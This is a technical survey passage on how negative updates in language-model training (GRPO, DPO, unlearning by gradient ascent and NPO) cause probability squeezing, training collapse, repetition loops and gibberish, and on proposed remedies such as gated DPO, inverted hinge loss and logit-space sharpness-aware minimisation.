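Deng, Ren and colleagues score each token in a wrong answer by how much penalising it is expected to lower the likelihood of the correct answers in the same group. The score depends on how similar the token's hidden embedding and prediction error are to those of tokens in the correct answers. Their method, NTHR, weakens the penalty on high-scoring tokens. In the single-update test, this raised the likelihood of the correct answers more than the full penalty did on every problem, while sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly.

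The effect on accuracy was smaller. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average over five tests was 41.1% with GRPO, 39.8% without negative updates and 41.9% with NTHR. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average was 33.9% with GRPO and 36.3% with NTHR, but the whole gain came from AMC, a 40-problem test on which the model solved five more problems. It did slightly worse on the other four tests combined. The evidence that NTHR protects correct answers is therefore better than the evidence that it improves the final model.

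### Collapse in search agents

Displacement gets much worse when a model alternates between writing queries and reading results, as a search agent does. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four models.

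In the run examined most closely, the probability of correct answers first stayed flat while rewards rose. It then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while rewards kept rising and gradients remained stable. After that, it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the rewards fell. Between steps 120 and 140, a single GRPO update made the correct answers less likely on more than half of the questions tested.

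Two features of search explain why penalising wrong answers does so much damage. First, many wrong answers begin correctly. By training step 140, the first query in about 60% of them retrieved the same documents as a correct answer did. GRPO penalises that query anyway, and the query's probability fell faster than that of the next step in the answer. Second, search results insert text that the model did not write, and the model assigns lower probability to its own words after each round of this text. Less likely tokens receive larger updates, so each drop in probability strengthens the next negative update, a cycle that Deng, Li and colleagues call a death spiral.

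Entropy rose sharply before the collapse. Squeezing alone would lower entropy, so the pattern looks more like the penalised-peak runs of YSS and colleagues. This would make sense if the model was confident in the good opening queries that GRPO penalised, but Deng, Li and colleagues did not classify tokens by the model's confidence.

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty whenever an update makes a query or reply less likely in an answer with a positive or zero advantage. The penalty applies only to the tokens whose probability fell. A weak penalty delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a stronger one prevented it for the 500 steps shown. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average score over seven question-answering tests rose from 0.350 to 0.480. The lower figure comes from an earlier project's best checkpoint before collapse, and the two set-ups allowed different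 numbers of search rounds, so LLDS may not account for all of the improvement. The evidence on stability is more direct because the runs with different penalty strengths used the same set-up.

### When samples go stale

Samples become off-policy when a system makes several updates on one large batch of answers. Systems that generate and train at the same time use even older samples. Small differences between the generation and training software have a similar effect.

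Stale samples break the cancellation. Suppose the older model chose option i with probability μ_i, the current model gives it p_i, and all the options fail at the same rate w. Without any correction, the average step is

Δz_i = η w (p_i − μ_i) for negative updates

Δz_i = η (1 − w)(μ_i − p_i) for positive updates

If an option's probability has risen from 0.6 under the older model to 0.7, negative updates on the older model's samples raise it further, while positive updates pull it back towards 0.6. Off-policy negatives are more dangerous than off-policy positives because they amplify any movement away from the older model, even movement that happened by chance.

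PPO and GRPO correct for staleness with their probability ratio, here p_i/μ_i. Multiplying by this ratio restores the on-policy average within a given context, but doesn't account for how often the current model would reach that context. The usual limits also stop a penalised token's update once its probability has fallen far enough, but they don't cap the ratio if the token has become more likely. A token that is now five times as likely as when the older model sampled it therefore receives five times the penalty. Petrenko and colleagues report that repeated updates on the same batch amplify the loss of entropy, although training on fresh samples can also reduce entropy.

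Some systems don't record the sampling probabilities, so they can't compute the ratio. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that the advantages in a group may then sum to zero while the contributions to the loss do not. Each contribution also depends on the answer's current log-probability, so answers to which the model now assigns low probability can outweigh the others and make training unstable.

One remedy is to lower the baseline, the amount subtracted from each answer's reward, which is usually the average reward. Arnal and colleagues at Meta proposed this as Asymmetric REINFORCE. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the usual baseline of 0.25 gives advantages of 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. A baseline of 0.15 gives 0.85 and −0.15. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* both show that lowering the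 baseline is equivalent to adding a term that imitates all of the older model's answers. In the equations above, this term acts like the positive updates and pulls the model back. It would have no effect on average if the answers were freshly sampled from the current model.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared Asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO on stale samples. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics tests, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%) but lower on AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%).

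*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ratio but tapers it, treating positive and negative examples differently. The paper reports stable training even on entirely old data, without a term that ties the model to a reference copy. Using the negative examples properly also gave higher accuracy than discarding them, which is evidence against removing all negative updates, as WAPO does.

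*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open-weight model, describes a more selective filter. It drops an answer from the loss when the answer's advantage is negative and the current model has diverged too far from the one that sampled it. Answers with positive advantages stay in even when the divergence is just as large. The stated reason is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while highly off-policy mistakes can mislead it. The filter made some otherwise unstable training runs more stable.

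### Why the experiments disagree

The length of training helps explain why negative-only training looked good to Zhu and colleagues but bad to YSS and colleagues. Both groups saw quick early progress and a later decline. Noise and small biases have little effect over a short run but accumulate over a long one, and without positive updates nothing directly restores a good token that has lost probability by accident. Staleness can't explain the difference, since both groups made several updates on each batch.

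The model's starting ability also matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of the MATH problems, so its errors were often isolated and it had good alternatives available. On SynLogic, the model that Weighted-REINFORCE ruined had few good alternatives whose probability could be raised. Nearly all the evidence for negative-only training comes from Qwen models on mathematics.

Negative updates that suppress unlikely tokens too much make the model overconfident, and those that suppress likely tokens too much make its output random. GRPO can run for a long time without either failure because it combines both kinds of negative update with positive ones. It becomes fragile when something upsets this balance, such as old samples, a strict limit that removes mostly unlikely tokens, or wrong answers that share their first steps with correct ones.

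Negative updates seem to act mainly as a restraint. This fits the endpoint probing of PPO and GRPO, in which negative updates pointed away from the model's final answers. Removing them lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score by 1.3 points in experiments by Deng, Ren and colleagues, but it made YSS and colleagues' search agents more stable and usually more accurate. Negative updates are therefore most useful when the samples are fresh and the model is already fairly good at the task, and least useful in long multi-step tasks, where a wrong answer may contain many correct actions.

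## How distorted probabilities become repetition and broken text

Users see only the text that a model generates from its probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a temperature T controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit by T. A low temperature widens the gaps between logits, so sampling comes close to greedy decoding.

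Squeezing has a similar effect because it increases the top token's lead. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO run, the top token's probability typically rose from about 0.32 to 0.53 for 100-token responses. If it rose by that much at every position, the chance of sampling the top token ten times in a row would rise from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 570.

### Why one repeat leads to another

Greedy decoding already produced repetitive text in models trained without negative updates. In the 2019 baseline of Welleck and colleagues, for example, 43% of sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model's top choice for the next word had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the real next word.

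In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues examined why such loops persist. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, repeated each sentence up to 100 times, and measured the probability of its tokens at every repeat. After one repeat, more than 90% of the tokens were more likely than they had been initially, and their probability kept rising with further repeats before levelling off. This happened even with strings of random tokens, but probability rose faster and further for sentences that were more probable to begin with. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

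Once a loop has begun, small changes in token probability can greatly change how long it lasts. If the loop is ten tokens long and each token has probability p, the model completes another cycle with probability p¹⁰. On average, it completes about half a cycle more at p = 0.9, about nine more at 0.99, and about 99 more at 0.999.

The same build-up occurs in models that speak and listen at once. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that the word dominating a loop, often a common one such as "of" or "okay", was already becoming more frequent before the loop started. When the researchers inserted "purple" into a conversation, the model said it more often over the next 20 seconds, and more insertions had a larger effect.

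### Loops in reasoning models

Looping returned with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Both had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning. Another small model looped in 30% of its responses, although the model it learned from looped in only 4%.

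Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built 700 problems that provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 on about 5% to 7%. Some loops repeated digits and others repeated statements. Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, repeated digits about as often as reasoning models did but hardly ever repeated statements. At the start of a loop, the entropy of the next-token distribution dropped towards zero. Before a statement loop, the model had usually been rephrasing the same ideas for some time. Raising the temperature made loops rarer, but digit loops persisted even at a temperature of 1.

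Loops don't require negative updates. Pipis and colleagues trace them to imperfect learning from examples. Suppose that at some step the teacher moves forward 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five ways forward is correct, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each one 14%. Going back is then the most likely choice, so greedy decoding always picks it.

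Squeezing would make this worse. The sum of squared probabilities in that context is 0.188, so a small negative update on a very unlikely token would raise the probability of going back, currently 0.30, and lower the probability of each of the five ways forward.

### How strong the link to squeezing is

The link from squeezing to repetition is partly an inference. There is direct evidence that suppressing unlikely tokens sharpens a distribution and that repeats reinforce themselves, but the evidence that squeezing in real training causes repetition loops is weaker. Ren and Sutherland say only that squeezing "might" make a model keep repeating phrases. When they changed the training to weaken squeezing, they compared the resulting answers by win rate, which doesn't measure repetition.

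The reinforcement learning runs by YSS and colleagues provide better evidence. When only penalised valley tokens contributed to the loss, the case where squeezing is strongest, entropy fell and the model's text became confident, repetitive or generic. They describe the text and show examples, but don't measure how often it repeats. Positive updates can also narrow a model's output. Late in training with RAFT++, a method that learns only from successful answers, the model often skipped its reasoning and wrote little more than "Answer: 3."

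Xu and colleagues found that more probable sentences reinforce themselves faster, which also fits the inference. However, they compared different sentences within one model, and testing the inference requires comparing a squeezed model with an unsqueezed one.

A token can also become a very frequent output without repeating in a loop. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token given only the last two. Most of the Pythia and GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the same text, ended up at the newline token more often than at any other. The Pythia models then repeated it forever, while the GPT-Neo models nearly always moved on. A token loops only if it is the most probable token after itself, and squeezing guarantees this only if the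 token was already the most likely competitor there. These results apply to very short contexts, and in most of the models tested the effect disappeared with 16 tokens of context.

Researchers also haven't settled what makes models repeat themselves. Vera Zúñiga contrasts explanations based on repetition in the training text with those based on the trained network. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two mechanisms inside the network. Attention heads that continue earlier patterns can come to dominate the output, or attention can fall back onto tokens with little information, such as newlines. Pipis and colleagues showed that the data can matter too. In a small model trained on an artificial path-finding task, making one training example in 1,000 an endless loop was enough for the probability of looping to rise with each repeat.

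### Why squeezing alone does not produce gibberish

In the tea example, squeezing makes the model more certain of "cup". The text becomes predictable but still makes sense, because the top token was already a good choice. The output turns into nonsense only if the top tokens stop being the most likely or tokens that don't fit gain a lot of probability.

Suppression could break text by lowering the probability of common function words such as "of" and "the", which appear in nearly every text a trainer might suppress. Suppose "of" has a probability of 0.99 after "as a matter". If updates made in other contexts lower its logit by 5 relative to the other tokens, its probability falls to 0.40, and the remaining 0.60 is spread over thousands of tokens that break the phrase. Greedy decoding would still choose "of", but sampling would choose a wrong token about 60% of the time. The same fall in the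 logit of "mug" after "She poured the tea into a" would do no harm, because the model would choose "cup" or "pot" instead.

Gradient ascent initially has little effect on function words that the model predicts confidently, because its updates barely change a word with probability 0.99. The updates grow stronger as the word loses probability, and those that spread from contexts where the word was unlikely are not limited in this way. This may cause gibberish in practice, but confirming that hypothesis would require measuring function words across many contexts.

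Training can also break text by pushing down the most likely tokens themselves. Their probability then moves to all the competing tokens, including ones that make no sense. *ReLearn* describes a "probability seesaw" in which suppressing one top token after another eventually scatters the probability over random tokens.

The resulting text can be both senseless and repetitive. *ReLearn* asked unlearned Llama 2 models how fans could contact an invented person. The gradient ascent and NPO models both wrote "at" over and over. On a question about an invented author, the gradient ascent model produced a string of dollar signs and question marks, and the NPO model produced only newlines. The damage spread to facts the models should have kept. The gradient ascent model began its answer to a question about another person's awards with "Besides the at at the Venice Lux at at the 2018".

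Self-reinforcement could explain how a scattered distribution leads a model to repeat a word with confidence. When no token stands out, the model picks a poor one almost by chance, and once that token is in the context, repeating it becomes the most likely prediction. Xu and colleagues found that even random strings became more likely the more they were repeated. *ReLearn* doesn't test this explanation.

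YSS and colleagues found both kinds of failure in reinforcement learning. In low-entropy collapse, the model produces malformed, repetitive text, while in high-entropy collapse it produces varied text unrelated to the task. A loop of "at" could come from either kind of training, so we can't tell from the final text alone which updates caused it.

### How one bad token leads to more

A model predicts each token from the text it has already written, so a mistake becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Welleck and colleagues note that ordinary training uses only contexts from human text. Training therefore includes few examples of text that follows the kinds of mistakes the model makes, and the model's predictions after them may be worse.

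Suppose each token has a small chance ε of being a serious error. The chance of writing 200 tokens without one is (1 − ε)²⁰⁰. The last column of the table assumes that the first error raises the error rate to 10% for the rest of the text.

| Error rate per token | Chance of no error in 200 tokens | Average errors if the rate stays the same | Average errors if the first one raises it to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
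| 0.1% | 82% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 13% | 2.0 | 12.2 |

Going from the first row to the last would barely change the model's average predictions. The good tokens' combined probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, and if each loses the same fraction of its probability, perplexity on good text rises by less than 1%. Yet the share of clean 200-token answers drops from 82% to 13%.

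Sampling only from the model's most likely tokens can prevent many such errors. But *ReLearn* allowed only the top five at each position and still got gibberish, so bad tokens had reached the top five, and rare draws of unlikely tokens can't explain the result.

Real errors are also less independent than the calculation assumes. In the path-finding task, Pipis and colleagues trained a model on examples split evenly among five routes from a junction. The model developed slight preferences that persisted, and its top choice stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Its second choice stayed the same on 60%, even though greedy decoding never took it, so the model wasn't just copying its earlier choices. Pipis and colleagues conclude that accumulated errors can speed up looping but aren't necessary for it.

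### What the common measures detect and miss

The usual measures of text quality disagree about collapsed models because each responds to a different kind of failure.

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the model's own output | Text that the model itself finds unlikely | Loops, which get excellent scores |
| Perplexity on human text | General damage to the predictions | Failures that begin only after the model's own mistakes |
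| Entropy of the next-token distribution | Sharpening and flattening | Whether the likely tokens make sense |
| Repeated sequences | Word-for-word loops | Varied gibberish and loops in meaning |
| Greedy-token probability | A growing lead for the top token | Whether that token is a good one |
| KL divergence from the original model | How far the predictions have moved | Whether the change is an improvement |

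Perplexity on the model's own output, where lower is supposed to be better, can rank answers in the wrong order. In *ReLearn*, the answer that repeated "at" endlessly had a perplexity of 1.22, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.82. The original model's fluent answer scored 7.43, and a fluent answer that left out the private details scored 46.74.

*ReLearn* therefore proposes a Linguistic Score, which combines perplexity (PPL) with two measures of vocabulary, Brunet's index (BI) and Honoré's statistic (HS). The formula simplifies to

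LS = 3 / (3 + PPL + BI + 1/HS)

Brunet's index is 128 for the "at" loop and between 6 and 9 for the fluent answers. The score is 0.02 for the loop, 0.16 for the original answer and 0.05 for the answer without private details. The ranking is better, but almost entirely because of Brunet's index, and a fluent answer still scores lower if it is unexpected.

Perplexity on human text can distinguish an uncertain model from a confidently wrong one. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (2024) measured the logarithm of perplexity on 1,000 samples of web text. For GPT2-XL it was 2.66 before unlearning. An unlearning baseline called SeUL raised it to 10.82 on one task and to 96.95 on a larger one. A model that gave all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equal probability would score 10.82, so on the smaller task the model did no better than guessing uniformly. On the larger task it did far worse, which is possible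 only if it was confident in the wrong tokens.

Entropy can describe the model's predictions or the finished text. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) measures fluency by the entropy of the finished text, computed from how often each pair and triple of tokens appears. A single word repeated 128 times scores zero, but 128 different words in random order get the highest possible score for that length, so this measure can't detect varied gibberish.

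Counts of repeated sequences depend on the threshold. The 30-token rule that Pipis and colleagues use would miss a model that keeps rephrasing the same idea. Duan and colleagues found that such rephrasing often comes before a word-for-word loop. Some repetition is also correct, such as the six digits that repeat forever in the decimal form of 1/7.

A rise in greedy-token probability is the most direct sign of squeezing, but ordinary fine-tuning also raises it. KL divergence grows whether a distribution sharpens or flattens. In the unlearning runs by Zhang and colleagues, models produced gibberish when KL divergence exploded and fluent text with wrong facts when it stayed moderate and stable.

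Standard ability tests can miss this problem. Human judges in *ReLearn* rated the fluency of the gradient ascent model's answers at 1.02 out of 5, but its score fell only from 45.2% to 44.2% on MMLU and from 19.0% to 18.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The damage seems to have been concentrated on questions that resembled the ones the model was supposed to forget.

### An experiment to test the link

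To find out whether squeezing causes repetition, researchers would need to change the amount of squeezing without changing how far the unwanted tokens fall. They could start with three copies of one model and a set of unlikely tokens to suppress:

- Copy A undergoes gradient ascent on those tokens.
- Copy B learns to give the tokens the same lower probabilities as copy A does, with all the competitors keeping their original shares.
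- Copy C suppresses nothing, but trains on a sharpened version of its own predictions until its greedy-token probability matches copy A's.

Training should stop well before any copy collapses. The researchers would use human text to check that predictions had sharpened in copies A and C but not in B, since updates to shared weights could change predictions in other contexts. They would generate thousands of continuations with greedy decoding and with sampling, and count repeated sequences. They could also insert repeated sentences into the context, as Xu and colleagues did, to see whether repeats reinforce themselves faster in the sharpened copies.

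If squeezing causes loops by sharpening the distribution, A and C should both loop more than B. If A and B loop equally often, and more than the original model, the cause is something else about suppression, such as its effects on other contexts. If A loops and C doesn't, a sharper distribution is not enough to cause loops, and the effect depends on which tokens gain the probability.

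## Ways to suppress tokens with less damage

Some remedies change the training schedule or the data. Trainers can fine-tune on the rejected responses first, phase in the negative updates late (as controlled DPO does), or discard some of those updates (as WAPO and the filter in *DeepSeek-V3.2* do). Other methods keep the negative updates but change their size, which tokens they target, where the removed probability goes, or the point at which training computes the gradient.

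Weakening the negative update on a single token makes the other tokens' probabilities change more slowly, but along the same path, unless it also changes the balance between negative updates and everything else the model is learning.

### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Mouiche and Bahi add a gate γ to the rejected half of DPO:

L = −log σ( β [ r⁺ − γ r⁻ ] ), where γ = σ( α(s − τ) )

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the log-ratios log(p/p_ref) of the preferred and rejected responses, and s measures how likely the rejected response currently is. One version sets s to the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, with a threshold τ of 0.10 and a sharpness α of 50. The push against the rejected response keeps 99% of its strength when that mean is 0.2, and 8% when it is 0.05. The other version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, with a threshold of 0.005, and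 its gate never falls below 0.44.

The gate weakens only the rejected half, so it changes the direction of the combined step. In the two-weight model of gradient entanglement, with gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), a DPO step changed the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses by −0.1 and −0.3. With a gate of 0.44, the changes are +0.01 and −0.02. With a gate of 0.1, they are +0.08 and +0.15, so the rejected response becomes more likely.

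Gating also makes the gap between the two responses grow more slowly, so DPO's shared weight shrinks more slowly and the preferred response gets more training. The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH.

| Method | Growth of the gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Fine-tuning on both kinds of response, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
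| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate on the geometric mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate on the tenth percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

*DPO-Shift* (2025) scales down the rejected term of every pair by the same factor, which barely helped here. IPO trains toward a fixed gap, and Cal-DPO adds a fixed target for each response's log-ratio. Gated training ends with a much smaller gap than DPO, so less suppression may explain some of the protection, but it can't explain all of it, because IPO reached the same gap as the first gate and did more than five times as much damage to unrelated text. Cal-DPO comes close to the gated results without a gate, which suggests that a stopping point matters about as much as detecting unlikely responses.

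With the gate, the preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. The size of the effect is less certain. A separate test of different thresholds, supposedly with the same training budget, gave −4.84 for DPO and +3.50 for the first gate.

There is little evidence that the answers improved. Language-model judges preferred the gated models in 52.0% to 68.7% of cases, but each comparison used only 30 prompts, judged twice. These figures don't fit the described design, since 60 yes-or-no judgements can give 51.7% or 53.3% but not 52.0%. Both the gated and ungated models often fell into repetition loops, which Mouiche and Bahi attribute to the small training budget. In one comparison, the judge preferred an ungated answer that repeated "flat" more than 50 times.

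### Whether updates on unlikely tokens freeze

Mouiche and Bahi write that a negative update on a very unlikely class "effectively freezes", and that the gate keeps the update effective. The softmax calculation contradicts this, since the update stays strong even when the top class's probability can barely increase.

The gate helps by weakening that update. When one class has nearly all the probability, a step with η = 1 cuts the probability of each unlikely competitor by about 63%. With a gate of 0.38, the value reported for the simulation, the cut is about 32%. The gate couldn't make a frozen update effective again, because multiplying it by 0.38 only makes it smaller.

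### The same idea in vision-language models

Mouiche and Bahi believe that their gate is the first of its kind, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, had already used a very similar one for models that take images and text. Their "cooling weight" also multiplies the rejected half of DPO:

w = σ( (ℓ − ℓ_floor) / T )

where ℓ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token, ℓ_floor is a threshold and T sets how gradual the change is. Because this gate works on a logarithmic scale, it can fall almost to zero.

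After ordinary DPO, the top token's probability often exceeded 80% in sample predictions, while the weighted version kept it at 50% to 60%. On COCO, an image-captioning test, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 142.6 with the full method and 136.9 with DPO. According to the abstract, most of the gains come from the cooling weight, but in the paper's ablation, replacing this adaptive weight with a fixed one lowered the score by only 1.1 points, while skipping the method's first stage lowered it by 5.0.

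That first stage combines likelihood training with a penalty on rejected captions:

L = −log p(y⁺) + λ max( 0, C + log p(y⁻) )

Zhang, Cai and colleagues describe the penalty as preventing the model from suppressing these captions too much. Under the formula, the penalty pushes a caption's log-probability down only when it is above −C. It is therefore gradient ascent with a stopping point, which even the unlikelihood loss lacks.

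Another ablation returned the easiest rejected captions to training, and the score fell to 137.4. This fits the squeezing account, but it also suggests that the cooling weight is not enough by itself, since the weight should already have made those captions nearly harmless.

*Rethinking DPO* proposes another fading weight. Its Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability p with the mixture λp + (1 − λ)p_ref, so pushing p far below p_ref barely lowers the loss. At λ = ½, the weight is half of NPO's weight at β = 1, so it fades just as early on long responses.

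### Supporting good text

A trainer can also tell the model what to produce. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty to DPO when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was at the start:

L = −log σ( β [ r⁺ − r⁻ − λ max(0, −r⁺) ] )

Once DPO-Positive's penalty is active, the positive update is 1 + λ times as strong relative to the negative one. Multiplying the negative update by a gate of 1/(1 + λ) gives the same direction, but a gate takes effect when the rejected response has low probability, while DPO-Positive's penalty takes effect when the preferred response's probability falls.

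The penalty changes the gradient as soon as the preferred response falls below its starting probability, contrary to the objection in *Rethinking DPO* that it becomes substantial only when that response's probability approaches zero. However, the loss can still decrease while the preferred response becomes less likely, if the rejected response's log-probability falls more than 1 + λ times as much as the preferred one's. The paper also found that rejected responses still had a strong influence on training.

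Later methods put the likelihood term outside the logistic function:

L = L_DPO − λ log p(y⁺)

The extra term then keeps its full strength after DPO's own weight has faded. It protected the preferred responses in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* and the refusals in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. But it has little direct effect on the contexts of the rejected response, so squeezing can continue there.

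Better probabilities also don't guarantee a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed plain DPO after correction for multiple tests.

The retain loss plays the same role in unlearning. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) points out that it can give gradient ascent a stopping point.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the answer that the starting model would write by greedy decoding, which is where squeezed probability is likely to go. A gate controls when the penalty applies. This should help when the greedy answer is poor, but if the answer is good, the penalty suppresses text worth keeping.

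### Naming a replacement

The inverted hinge loss names a replacement token directly. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, define it as

L = 1 + p_s − p_v

where v is the most likely competitor of s. A gradient descent step changes the logits by

Δz_s = −η p_s (1 + p_v − p_s)

Δz_v = +η p_v (1 + p_s − p_v)

Δz_i = +η p_i (p_s − p_v) for every other token i

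In the tea example, with η = 1, the logit changes are:

| Token | Probability | Ascent on "cup" | Hinge on "cup" | Ascent on "hat" | Hinge on "hat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.600 | −0.400 | −0.390 | +0.600 | +0.246 |
| mug | 0.250 | +0.250 | +0.338 | +0.250 | −0.148 |
| pot | 0.100 | +0.100 | +0.035 | +0.100 | −0.059 |
| bowl | 0.040 | +0.040 | +0.014 | +0.040 | −0.024 |
| hat | 0.010 | +0.010 | +0.004 | −0.990 | −0.016 |

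This loss changes where the probability goes, but it sends even more of it to the token that squeezing already favours. When the trainer suppresses "hat", the logit of "cup" gains 0.394 on that of "mug", compared with 0.350 under gradient ascent. The loss is bounded, but it reaches its minimum of zero when v has all the probability, which is a completely squeezed distribution.

It still did much less damage than gradient ascent in practice. Cha and colleagues made GPT-Neo models forget 32 memorised passages of 200 tokens each, and stopped training each model once it reproduced them no better than unseen text. The table gives perplexity on other text, where lower is better. The last two columns include a retain loss.

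| Model size | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | Inverted hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.8 | 577.8 | 54.2 | 18.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.5 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.4 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 10.7 |

The results are probably good because memorised tokens start out much more likely than the alternatives, and training stops before the replacement takes all the probability. The steps are also smaller once a token is unlikely. For "hat", the whole vector of logit changes is about a quarter as long as under gradient ascent, so less of the update spreads to other contexts.

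A more complete approach specifies the whole distribution. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes a loss by Russinovich and colleagues that removes the unwanted token from the model's original predictions and trains the model to match what remains. Removing "cup" gives targets of 0.625 for "mug", 0.25 for "pot", 0.1 for "bowl" and 0.025 for "hat". With all the competitors included, the first step is the same as with the unlikelihood loss. After that, the fixed target corrects any competitor that gains more than its original share, and the updates stop when the model matches the target. However, the original alternatives may include another way of giving the same unwanted answer.

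### Penalising fewer words

Most words are ordinary even in a passage that a trainer wants to remove. Zhou and colleagues separate unwanted words, such as an author's birthplace, from general words, such as "the". They used GPT-4o to label the words in TOFU's short answers. For the longer MUSE texts, they hid each word in turn, had a small model, DistilBERT, predict it, and counted the word as general if the prediction was correct.

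Penalising only the unwanted words leaves the direction of each remaining update unchanged, and shared weights still carry it to the general words. This is why selecting words did not by itself protect a model trained with NPO. Zhou and colleagues therefore train the model to keep the general words and replace NPO with a loss on the unwanted token's raw logit:

L = −(2/β) log σ( β(z_ref − z) )

where z_ref is that logit before unlearning. For several unwanted tokens, the loss averages the differences. With fixed features, it lowers the unwanted token's logit and leaves all the others alone. The competitors therefore keep their shares. The push also fades as z falls.

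A network could reduce this loss by lowering every logit equally, which would leave the unwanted token just as likely. Real training also changes the features, which lowers the logits of tokens whose rows in W resemble the unwanted token's row.

On TOFU, the combined method kept over 85% of the model's utility when forgetting 1% or 5% of the authors, and 70% when forgetting 10%. Zhou and colleagues report each method's results from the epoch with its best forget quality, but a trainer can't identify that epoch without a retrained model for comparison.

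The main difficulty is identifying which tokens to suppress. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports that true labels for these tokens substantially improve the balance between forgetting and utility, but such labels are expensive or unavailable. Its method instead learns a weight for each token from how strongly forgetting that token conflicts with the text to keep. To identify the tokens, *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) compares the model's predictions with and without access to the forget set.

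Two other methods use entropy in opposite ways. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) treats high-entropy predictions as a sign of informative words, while *ALTER* (2026) applies the inverted hinge loss to low-entropy tokens. Both can make sense, because a name is hard to predict in unfamiliar text but may become easy to predict once a model has memorised the passage. The model may then predict the name as confidently as a comma, and entropy alone can't distinguish the two.

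### Correcting the direction of the step

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trace squeezing to the curvature of the loss. They track the residual p − e_s, the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the one-hot vector for the suppressed token. Each step of gradient ascent with learning rate η multiplies the residual's component in a direction of curvature λ by about 1 + ηλ. The residual therefore grows fastest in high-curvature directions, which mostly involve moving probability between likely tokens.

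Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. For a negative update, this changes the residual's growth factor to about 1 + η(λ − cλ²), where c is proportional to ρ. The correction term, ηcλ², is therefore largest where the residual would grow fastest.

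The correction directly opposes squeezing. To first order, it subtracts from each token's logit change an amount proportional to the probability that the token would otherwise gain. If the trainer suppresses "hat" with η = 1 and c = 1, the logit of "cup" rises by 0.49 instead of 0.60, and that of "mug" rises by 0.29 instead of 0.25.

Ordinary sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) nearly doubles training time. Luo and colleagues apply it only to the output matrix W, which adds 2% to 3% to training time. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, their version raised the probability of preferred responses and stopped the probability of the most confident responses from growing.

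With Pythia-2.8B, the win rate against the starting model rose from 70.5% to 72.3% on Anthropic-HH, and from 84.2% to 89.6% on summaries of Reddit posts. These results use the best of three values of ρ. With the other two, the win rates on Anthropic-HH were 69.5% and 68.5%, slightly lower than with DPO alone.

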